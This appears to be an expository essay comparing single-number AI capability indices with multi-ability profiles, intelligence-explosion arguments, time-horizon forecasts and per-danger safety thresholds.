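Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median on even one faculty has significant cognitive weaknesses. Most people would fail this standard. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only 1 adult in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. If scores followed bell curves and every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, the share would be 1 in 11. The standard may still suit a machine meant to replace any of a large number of people, but it is much stricter than matching a typical person.

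The profiles in the paper describe hypothetical systems, because many of the necessary tests don't exist. Burnell and colleagues found the largest gaps in tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. In March 2026 Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions, offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these five faculties. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), an entrant's account, describes a test submitted for executive functions. Burnell and colleagues promised the results for 1 June, but it's unclear what happened to them. Even a good winning test would still have to be given to a representative sample of people before it could contribute to a profile.

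### Rating what each question demands

A model's average score on a test doesn't show which questions it will get right. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, address this by describing questions and models on the same scales. Their method, ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), works like this:

1. Write a guide for each of 18 scales that describes what a question at each level requires, from 0 to 5 and above. Eleven scales cover general capabilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The remaining two measure how unusual and how long a question is, since both can make it harder.
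2. Rate every question on every scale. GPT-4o did this for 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, producing 289,944 ratings.
3. Give the questions to a model and plot how often it succeeds at each level of each scale. Success becomes rarer as the demands increase.
4. Summarise each curve as one number, the model's ability on that scale. Roughly, this is the level up to which the model usually succeeds.
5. Rate a new question on the 18 scales and use the ratings to estimate the model's chance of answering it correctly.

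Five people rated a sample of the questions to check the guides. Their agreement averaged 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and GPT-4o's agreement with their eventual consensus averaged 0.86.

Ability profiles can explain why some models do well on one mathematics test and badly on another. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but 13.3% on the harder set of olympiad problems in OlymMATH. Its abilities in quantitative reasoning, logical reasoning and abstraction are 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2. A typical GSM8K question demands levels 2, 1 and 0 on these scales, well below the model's abilities. A typical question from the harder OlymMATH set demands about level 4, and level 5 on some scales.

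The same model scored 59.1% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 61.8% on the easier olympiad problems. GPQA demands less reasoning than those problems but also requires knowledge of natural and applied science, so someone who treated both as reasoning tests would misread the scores.

Epoch's index estimates a benchmark's difficulty from how models perform on it, so the estimates can change when new models arrive. An ADeLe rating depends only on the question and the guide, so researchers can produce it before any model has tried the question.

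### How well the ratings predict success

Zhou and colleagues measured the accuracy of their predictions with a statistic called the AUROC. It is the probability that the predictor gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question that the model got right than to a randomly chosen one that it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

For new questions from tasks in the predictor's training data, the ADeLe Team reports figures between 0.78 and 0.88 for the 15 models, with an average of 0.82. For questions from tasks not in that data, the average was 0.80. This small drop is impressive because statistical predictors often do much worse outside their training data. But some of the accuracy may come from distinguishing easy tasks from hard ones, which is simpler than predicting which questions within a task a model will get wrong.

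Zhou and colleagues also compared ADeLe with more automatic predictors. One used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a question's text, and another used a language model trained to predict success directly. ADeLe predicted success better than both, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. It also did better than sorting questions by subject or by type of learning.

A defender of single scores would want the 18 ratings compared with one rating of overall difficulty. Zhou and colleagues tried smaller selections of their scales and say that none came close to the full set. This is the best evidence from any of the four proposals that several numbers predict better than one. But it supports rating questions more directly than profiling models, since the predictor can learn from a model's past results on rated questions without using the 18 ability scores.

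The results are also old, as the newest models in the study include OpenAI's o1, from 2024. The questions are all text, so the study doesn't show whether the same scales would predict when Astra will misread a photograph.

### Measuring how uneven a profile is

Researchers often call AI models jagged without saying how jagged they are. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a measure. For each task, they calculate how far the model is from the human average:

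*z* = (model's score − human average) ÷ human standard deviation

They limit *z* to between −3 and 3, so that one extreme result can't dominate. The jaggedness index, *J*, is the standard deviation of a model's *z* values:

*J* = √(Σ(*z*ᵢ − *z̄*)² ÷ *N*), where *z̄* is the mean of the *z* values and *N* is the number of tasks

They illustrate it with two of Google's models and two tests. The mathematics test is AIME, a 15-question school competition on which people average 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. The visual test is ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles on which people average 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points.

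| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics score | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| Mathematics *z* | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| Visual score | 41% | 75% |
| Visual *z* | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mean *z* | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index *J* | 1.50 | 0.91 |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the mathematics value is (13.20 − 6.24) ÷ 3.5 = 1.99. With only two tasks, *J* is half the distance between the two *z* values, which is about 1.5. Gemini 3 Pro improved on both tests but more on the visual one, so its mean went up and its jaggedness went down.

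Morris and colleagues say that two tasks can only illustrate the method. The results also depend heavily on which people the models are compared with. The human figures for AIME come from strong young mathematicians, while those for the visual puzzles don't come from experts. If the models were compared with ordinary adults, who would presumably score close to zero on AIME, both would reach the limit of 3, and their jaggedness would rise from 1.50 and 0.91 to 2.01 and 1.26.

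The index does not measure how capable a system is. *J* is 0 both for a model that is one standard deviation below people on every task and for one that is two standard deviations above on every task. The index therefore needs to appear alongside the mean.

The limit of 3 causes a further problem for very capable systems. If a future model is 4 standard deviations above people in conversation and 40 above them in mathematics, both values become 3, and the model counts as perfectly smooth on the index. Morris and colleagues concede that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and suggest medians as an alternative.

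### Social cognition, introspection and altered states

The proposals differ a good deal in how much they include of the abilities that Pearce says IQ tests leave out:

| Proposal | Social cognition | Metacognition or introspection | Altered states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Spread across three abilities | No separate score | None |
| Burnell and colleagues | One of ten faculties | Metacognition is one of ten faculties | None |
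| Zhou and colleagues | One of 18 scales | Three scales for metacognition and critical thinking | None |
| Morris and colleagues | Depends on the tasks chosen | Depends on the tasks chosen | None |

Hendrycks and colleagues answer that their test does include social skills. They count empathy as common sense, reading faces as visual perception, and understanding other minds as reasoning. But these categories are worth 8 points in total, and most of the points for common sense and perception have nothing to do with people. Understanding other minds is worth 2 points, compared with 10 for speed. Social skills get so little weight largely because the test started from CHC theory, whose standard version has no broad social ability.

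Burnell and colleagues give social ability much more weight. Their version covers reading faces and tone of voice, understanding other minds, following social norms, cooperating and negotiating. It also includes deception and persuasion, which they note could be harmful.

Combining all of these abilities in one score could be misleading. AI models are more persuasive than skilled people in text but do badly at interpreting social scenes in pictures. A system that beat 95% of people at persuasion and 5% at interpreting scenes might average 50%, which would not accurately describe either ability.

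In Burnell and colleagues' framework, metacognition includes knowing one's own limits, judging how likely an answer is to be right, and noticing mistakes. A system could do some of this without introspection. For example, a model could report that it is bad at counting loops because it had read that language models are. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge about oneself might be just a special case of knowledge about the world.

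Zhou and colleagues' metacognition scales measure how much metacognition a question requires of the person or model answering it. They help predict success, but they don't test whether a model's reports about itself match what is happening inside it. The social scale rests on less evidence than most, with curves based on about 340 questions, compared with about 3,300 for logical reasoning. Models trained to reason at length scored higher on the social scale as well as in mathematics and logic.

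The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, published AI capability indicators in 2025. They cover nine abilities, including social interaction and metacognition, with five levels for each. The ADeLe Team objects that experts assign these levels by judgement instead of calculating them from test results. Using expert judgement lets the OECD cover abilities that have no good tests, but it makes the levels harder to check.

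None of these schemes includes altered states, which is unsurprising because they build on research into ordinary waking abilities and there is no accepted test of problem-solving across states. A framework that covers only what a system can accomplish also has no reason to include a state of consciousness that doesn't affect performance. Burnell and colleagues' profile comes closest to what Pearce wants, but a high social score would still not satisfy him if the system felt nothing.

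### Whether human categories fit machines

CHC theory groups abilities by how scores correlate across people, and those correlations may not hold across machines. Even the two lists based on human abilities differ in what they include. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the total score, while Burnell and colleagues omit it because it depends on hardware and network connections as well as thinking.

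Machines also have abilities that don't fit well into any list of human abilities. A language model receives text directly, whereas a person has to see or touch it. Some systems perceive distance with laser sensors, and others generate a finished image in one step. Morris and colleagues warn that researchers who use human categories may overlook such abilities.

Burnell and colleagues reply that their list is a starting point and that parts of it will probably prove irrelevant to machines. Hendrycks and colleagues say they set out to define human-level AI. Both replies are reasonable if the question is whether a machine can do what people can. They are less helpful to someone who wants to know everything a machine can do, including things no person would think of testing.

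Researchers could instead find the categories by factor analysis of AI models' own scores. The ADeLe Team prefers to define the scales in advance, because factor analysis would miss any ability that every model has or every model lacks.

Contrary to another of the team's claims, models can have only one to three underlying capabilities and still be jagged. Underlying capabilities, or factors, describe how scores differ between models, while jaggedness describes a model's profile relative to people's. Suppose that every model scores 30 points higher in mathematics than on pictures, while people score the same on both. The models' two scores would correlate perfectly, so one factor would describe all the differences between models, yet every model would be uneven compared with people.

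To show that a human category fits machines, researchers would need several tests of it in different formats. Models' scores on those tests should correlate more strongly with one another than with scores on tests of other categories. Nobody seems to have shown this for all ten of Burnell and colleagues' faculties. It may be difficult, because Zhu's benchmarks correlated so strongly with one another that only one factor passed a strict test.

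### Whether a test measures the same thing in a model

A test that works well for people may measure something else in a model. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the understanding of other minds with a question about whether Mary knows that her crisps are mouldy. GPT-4o answered such questions well but often failed to predict what the person would do next. People who can answer them can usually predict the behaviour too, so the questions are a fair test for people but may not be for a model.

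Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate this problem. They say solving their examples doesn't count as having the ability, and that testers should reword questions in case a model has seen them during training. Burnell and colleagues want unpublished tasks in several formats for the same reason. These precautions help rule out memorised answers, but they don't guarantee that a correct answer reflects the same ability in a model as in a person.

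ADeLe can show which abilities a test requires. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks were supposed to measure with those that their questions required. The best overlap was 40%, for a science benchmark, and nine had no overlap. Those nine include questions from the SAT and LSAT, which American universities and law schools use to select students. Universities have found these exams useful for predicting grades, so the zeros probably reflect the team's strict criteria as much as the exams themselves.

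GPT-4o rates questions using guides that people wrote, so its ratings reflect how demanding a question looks from a human point of view. They may miss things that make a question hard for a model, such as the way the software splits words into pieces. The ratings still predict success on new tasks, which suggests that such gaps don't make the ratings useless, at least for the models tested.

### When averaging brings the single number back

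News reports about Hendrycks and colleagues' profile can quote just the total, 57%. That total depends on weighting the abilities equally, and strong abilities can make up for missing ones.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to fix this by penalising unevenness. The method uses a family of averages:

AGI*ₚ* = ((*s*₁*ᵖ* + … + *sₙᵖ*) ÷ *n*)^(1/*p*)

Here *s*₁ to *sₙ* are the scores. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average, and lower values of *p* give low scores more influence. At *p* = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58% (its total in an earlier version of the scores) to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

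It's reasonable to penalise a missing ability, but the size of the penalty depends partly on an arbitrary choice. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing the model's zero for memory with 1% instead would give about 39%, yet the test is far too rough to distinguish 1% from almost nothing.

The score would also jump if GPT-5's memory improved slightly. In Fourati's example, raising the memory storage score from 0% to 30%, with nothing else changed, increases the ordinary average by 3 points and the geometric mean from 16% to about 55%. Fourati notes that the stricter score is closer to GPT-5's results on the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning puzzles, which ranged from about 10% to 18%, but there is no reason to expect percentages on two different tests to match.

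Hendrycks and colleagues agree that their total can mislead, since a system could score 90% overall and zero on memory storage. They recommend publishing the profile as well as the total. Burnell and colleagues don't use a total. Their standard of beating the median on every faculty is a simpler way to stop strengths from hiding a weakness, and it requires no arbitrary floor.

### Acting on a profile

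People can act quickly on one number, but with ten or eighteen they must first work out which ones matter. Morris and colleagues accept that information about jaggedness may confuse users, and suggest better public education and clearer interfaces. They also think ten to twenty categories is manageable. A buyer could more easily relate a list of practical skills to a job, but such lists can be very long. A European classification of work skills has about 14,000 entries.

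ADeLe offers a better solution because nobody has to read the profile. Software can rate each incoming question, estimate each model's chance of answering it, and either send it to the model most likely to succeed or decline to answer. The user sees one number, which applies to the question at hand. A profile can therefore be as easy to use as a capability index once someone has shown that it predicts success on the task.

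Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that research still needs to establish how the faculties they describe relate to performance in real work. They also say that anyone who deploys a system should test it on the work it will do. A hospital that wants an AI system to talk to patients would currently learn more from a supervised trial on a ward than from the system's percentile for social cognition.

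## What a single scale does to forecasts and safety decisions

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one, and so on. Good called the result an intelligence explosion.

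Good's definition doesn't require intelligence to be one quantity, because it compares the machine with people one activity at a time. The quantity enters with his conclusion, that human intelligence would be "left far behind". The philosopher Nick Bostrom made it explicit in *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose a system does all the work of improving itself, and its monthly effort equals a tenth of its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays at 1, its intelligence doubles about every seven months. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to its intelligence, it gains the same amount every month and there is no intelligence explosion.

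Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless it has a linear order. Saying that intelligence has doubled also requires a unit, because a ranking doesn't show how large the differences are. The Mohs scale, for example, ranks minerals by which can scratch which, and gives diamond 10 and corundum 9, although diamond is about four times as hard.

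### Kelly's objection

The technology writer Kevin Kelly thinks intelligence can't be measured on a single scale. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his website, The Technium, he argues that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. Squirrels remember where they buried thousands of acorns, which people can't do, but they are worse than people at most other things. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He expects AI to produce many new kinds of mind, each with its own strengths, because engineers always have to trade one strength against another.

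Kelly's conclusion is too strong. Burkart and colleagues found that one factor ordered primate species fairly well, so some animals can be ranked roughly on a single scale. A machine that beat every person at every task would be smarter than people whatever weights anyone gave the tasks. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* also finds Kelly's case unconvincing. Kelly answers that after 200 years of industry, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. That supports a reasonable guess about engineering, but it doesn't make the comparison meaningless.

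Kelly also wrote that there was "zero evidence" of AI improving exponentially on any measure. This is no longer true. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete, has doubled every few months. But Ho and colleagues found that their capability index rose in a straight line over much the same period, and they give a formula that connects the two:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69*C* − 4.58), where *C* is the model's capability

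| Model | Capability | Time horizon from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 23 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 3 hours |

The capability score rises by 0.49 and then by 0.56, while the horizon becomes six times and then eight times as long. Both columns describe the same models, so whether AI is "exploding" depends partly on the scale.

On some scales, an intelligence explosion can't continue for long. Hutter (2012), in *Can intelligence explode?*, asks what it could mean for intelligence to explode. On the universal intelligence scale that he and Legg proposed, no agent can score more than 1, so an agent that scored 0.6 could never double its score, however much its power over the world grew.

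### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defines superintelligence as being at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. This needs a scale on which to measure both distances. Chalmers knows that there may not be one, so he also gives a version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence. It makes three assumptions:

- Some ability amplifies itself, so that a system with more of it can build systems with proportionately more again.
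- People can build a system that has more of this ability than they do.
- Large enough increases in this ability bring increases in other abilities that people care about.

Programming might be the ability that amplifies itself, and some kind of reasoning might improve with it. This answers Kelly well, because programming could keep improving even if a squirrel and an octopus can't be ranked on a common scale. The argument then depends on whether gains in one ability bring gains in others.

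For progress to continue, the link from programming to better programmers has to be strong. If each generation is 10% better than the last, the 49th will be more than 100 times as good as the starting point. But if a gain of 10% leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, progress stalls at about 21% above the starting point, however many generations follow.

Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. He replies that small differences in design ability seem to have large effects, since Alan Turing helped to invent the computer and the average person invented nothing important. But Turing worked on a problem nobody had solved yet, whereas each new generation of AI would face the problems its predecessors found too hard. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the growth assumptions lack support and that Chalmers's defence of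 them fails. The history of computer chips gives some reason to agree. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

Waiting for training runs and experiments also limits progress. Suppose this waiting takes up 60% of the time needed to develop a new model, and programming takes up the other 40%. Infinitely fast programming would then make development only about 1.7 times as fast. A better researcher might need fewer experiments, which would raise this limit, but very good programming alone needn't cause very fast progress.

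The link from programming to other abilities can be looser. Chalmers requires only that, for any level of the other ability, some level of programming is enough to guarantee that level. A high correlation among today's models doesn't establish that such a level of programming exists. Suppose a model's skill at comforting people is 100 × *p* ÷ (*p* + 50), where *p* is its programming skill. Among four models with programming skills of 10, 20, 30 and 40, the two skills correlate at 0.99, but skill at comforting people can never reach 100, however good the programming gets.

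Companies now work on many abilities at once. If automated researchers concentrated instead on whatever made them better researchers, the correlation could also weaken at the stage where the argument depends on it. Chalmers himself calls the strength of the correlation an open question.

His argument is considerably stronger, though, when he adds that a system doesn't need an ability itself if it can build another system that has it. The people who built AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, were much weaker players than the program. But a computer can tell instantly who has won a game of Go, so AlphaGo could practise against itself millions of times. Nobody can check so quickly whether a negotiation led to a lasting agreement, whether a drug is safe after five years, or whether a grieving person felt understood, so abilities like these are the most likely to lag. Kelly makes a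 related point when he mocks "thinkism", the belief that more thinking could cure cancer without years of experiments.

The fallback has an odd consequence if Pearce is right that digital computers experience nothing. No amount of programming skill would give them altered states, but they could still help to create biological minds that explore such states. Pearce expects something like this, with people using AI to edit their own genes, becoming cleverer, and then getting better at editing. He thinks that changes passed down to children would add up over hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, and that adults who edit their own genes could go faster. His intelligence explosion relies on the same assumption of proportionate returns as Chalmers's, and he gives no more evidence for it.

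Chalmers therefore shows that an intelligence explosion doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity, but he doesn't show that every ability would explode together. He suspects that enough abilities would rise together to make an explosion interesting, and that the most likely obstacle is a decision by people or machines not to build successors.

### How Pearce's forecast has turned out

In 2012 Pearce predicted that growth in computing power would clearly speed up formal reasoning, and was unsure about the other five parts of full-spectrum superintelligence. They now stand as follows:

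- Formal reasoning has advanced at least as fast as he expected, and AI models now help to solve open problems in mathematics.
- Nobody can test a machine for the unified experience that he calls binding, and models still misjudge everyday scenes that people understand at a glance.
- There is no test for a unified self in the sense he means.
- Social ability has advanced very unevenly, since AI models out-persuade expert humans in text but do badly with social situations in pictures.
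- A sense of what matters has no agreed measure, and the evidence that models lack it comes mostly from users' complaints.
- No test exists for solving problems across states of consciousness, although some models have a narrow and unreliable form of introspection, which Pearce puts in the same category.

The forecast was right about formal reasoning, but he described the rest only as "murkier", which almost any outcome would fit. The social results also cut across his categories, because training on large amounts of text improved mathematics and persuasion together. Nor can anyone credit computing power alone, because better algorithms and data contributed too. (Chalmers wrote in 2010 that software was a bigger bottleneck than hardware.)

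### Forecasts with four numbers

Most people do very well on abstract visual puzzles and barely better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models do the opposite. No single number can put people and models in the right order on both. In September 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, published an extension of Epoch's one-number index that gives each model four abilities. Its formula is roughly:

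expected score = *c* + (1 − *c*) × σ(*a*₁*θ*₁ + *a*₂*θ*₂ + *a*₃*θ*₃ + *a*₄*θ*₄ − *d*)

Here *θ*₁ to *θ*₄ are the model's abilities, *a*₁ to *a*₄ measure how much the benchmark draws on each, and *d* is the benchmark's difficulty. The score from pure guessing is *c*, which is 0.25 for questions with four options, and σ is the S-shaped curve from Epoch's formula.

Suppose a four-option benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and draws equally on two abilities, with *a* = 1 for each. A test-taker with abilities of 1 and 1 has an expected score of 62.5%, the same as one with abilities of 3 and −1. The formula therefore allows a strength to make up for a weakness within a benchmark, as an ordinary average does. The lab also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but the fitting procedure didn't converge on a solution.

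The lab added nine groups of people as extra test-takers, including average people, skilled generalists, experts in a field, top performers and committees. It then extended the recent trend of the best models to see when they would pass each group:

| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best models in August 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI puzzles | Above average people, about level with skilled generalists | Experts by spring 2027, top performers by mid-2028 |
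| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate-level science questions | Probably above every group | Already passed |
| Agentic capabilities (long tasks with many steps) | Paid remote work, software engineering | About level with skilled generalists | Committees of experts by mid-2027 |
| Older question-answering | Reading and common-sense tests | Unknown, as nobody has run the main tests on recent models | None |

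The lab's own single-number scale hid these differences. To place people and models on it, the lab had to leave out eight benchmarks that people find easy, including the ARC-AGI puzzles. Someone who read only the science result would conclude that AI had already overtaken experts. That would be a bad basis for predicting when AI could take over an expert's job, because the timing depends more on the agentic trend.

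The science result is also narrower than its name implies. On one multiple-choice chemistry test, the best model scored 81% and people with doctorates in the field scored 43%. The lab says this reflects how much models recall across a whole field more than their ability to do research.

Using four abilities instead of one also gave much better predictions of scores that the lab had held back. The improvement was about 1,000 points on a standard measure of predictive accuracy, with a standard error of 33. This is good evidence that the extra numbers contain information. However, the comparison included people, and a single number was bound to fit their scores badly, so the gain might be much smaller among AI models alone.

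### Why the four sets of dates are fragile

Only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. With so little data, repeated runs of the program gave different sets of abilities. The lab got a consistent set only by adding two assumptions. It assumed that an expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist on every ability, and a committee at least as good as its members. It also assumed that each new model in a family is probably better than the last, unless the data show otherwise.

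The assumption about people strongly affects the dates. The lab's list of human scores contains no expert results on the ARC-AGI puzzles, and the top performers have results on only two benchmarks, neither an abstract puzzle test. The forecast that AI will pass experts on fluid intelligence in spring 2027 therefore compares models with experts without using any expert scores on those puzzles. There are also no human scores for the three benchmarks that best define the agentic ability.

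Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. In those runs, the best models were still below average people on fluid intelligence and about to pass every group on agentic tasks. Both solutions fit the scores equally well. The data also end before GPT-6 Astra, whose results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that the forecast dates for puzzles may be too late.

The forecasts also assume that progress will continue at the rate of the past year and a half. The evidence that AI passes people at different times on different abilities is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular date.

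### Time horizons by kind of task

METR's time horizon avoids one of these problems because it is measured in hours, a familiar unit. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The tasks are mostly in software, so a horizon may not apply to other work. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, July 2025) found that the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more for software, competition mathematics and science questions. Their horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, but were growing at a similar rate. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving system was growing more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

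A gap of 40 to 100 times amounts to between five and seven doublings, so if both horizons doubled every four months, computer use would be only about two years behind software. A company could plan for that lag, but it couldn't have learned of it from the software horizon alone. The gap is approximate because METR had to estimate some of the task lengths.

A model's time horizon also depends on the standard of success. When METR introduced the measure in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour at 50% success but only about 15 minutes at 80%. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), software maintainers reviewed changes written by AI agents and would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the automated tests. A horizon based on such tests can therefore overstate how much finished work a model can do.

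The measurements have become unreliable at the top of the range. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks near that length, but few of its tasks take people longer than a working day. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Better estimates would require paying experts to spend days or weeks on each new task.

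Long forecasts are difficult even if the trend continues. Ho and colleagues extended the trend in their capability index to October 2028 and converted the result into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. By their formula, an error of 0.1 in the capability score changes the horizon by about 45%. Nobody has tested models on enough tasks of that length to know whether the formula still works.

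### Separate thresholds for separate dangers

AI companies already use several numbers for some safety decisions. They publish safety frameworks that tie particular dangerous abilities to particular precautions. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets separate "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. A model is High in biology if it meaningfully helps someone with basic training make a known biological threat. It is High in AI self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer would.

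A model can be at different levels for different dangers. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026), OpenAI treated the model as High for biology and, as a precaution, for cyberattacks, but judged it below High for self-improvement. Seven months later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical for cyberattacks. Anthropic makes distinctions even within biology and chemistry. In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), it warns that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but concludes that the model hasn't crossed the threshold for novel weapons.

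An average could easily hide such differences. Suppose a regulator requires extra security for any model that scores above 80 on a dangerous ability:

| Model | Cyberattacks | Biology | AI research | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 35 | 20 | 50 |
| B | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |

Only model A needs the extra security, but a rule based on the average would treat B as the more dangerous model.

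Real models are rarely this uneven, because their benchmark scores correlate strongly. But even with a strong correlation, a model can be more dangerous than its overall score suggests. If a capability index correlated with cyber ability at 0.9 and the scores followed a bell curve, about one model in six would do at least 0.44 standard deviations better than the index predicted. On a cyber test with a standard deviation of 20 points, that is about 9 points, which could easily take a model past a threshold.

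Averages can also hide how badly one weakness affects a job with several steps. For example, an office assistant that has to understand a request, plan the work, write some code and then read the result from a screen might succeed at these steps 99%, 98%, 95% and 40% of the time. Its average would be 83%, but if the steps fail independently, it would finish the whole job only 37% of the time.

A buyer should take that weakness seriously, but a safety team shouldn't rely on it to prevent harm. An attacker could read the screen for the model and leave the rest to it. Memory features had a large effect on Astra's puzzle scores, which suggests that better software could also remove the weakness without any change to the model. The same profile can therefore justify rating a system low on usefulness and high on danger.

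Separate thresholds can also miss dangers, because they cover only the ones that someone chose to list. In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories its framework tracks, before the experiments in which AI models out-persuaded expert debaters. Pearce's complaint that IQ tests leave out social ability applies here too, since a framework with several scores can leave it out just as easily. Dangers can also combine: a scam might need both persuasion and hacking, and a model just below both thresholds could be better at it than a model just above only one.

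If Chalmers is right, the AI research threshold deserves special attention, because a model that greatly speeds up AI research could help later models pass the other thresholds sooner than trends in those capabilities suggest.

### Why a single index is still worth keeping

A single index is easy to understand, follows the general trend and predicts many benchmark scores fairly well. It also reduces noise. If ten tests have independent errors of equal size, their average has an error about a third as large. This makes an index better than any one test for noticing when progress suddenly speeds up, one of the uses Ho and colleagues propose for theirs.

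A single scale also needs much less data than a profile. All ten runs of the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's one-number version agreed, while its four-number version needed strong assumptions and still produced two different results for people. The choice is between a stable number that leaves out a lot and a richer description that may partly reflect its assumptions.

Governments already use single numbers to decide which models need closer attention. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The amount of calculation is a crude guide to ability, but officials can apply the threshold before anyone has tested the model. After testing begins, an unexpectedly high score on a capability index could similarly trigger a full set of separate tests for cyberattacks, biology and AI research.

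But a low score shouldn't exempt a system from those tests. A program that designs proteins but can't hold a conversation would score very low on a general index, and it could still help someone make a biological weapon.
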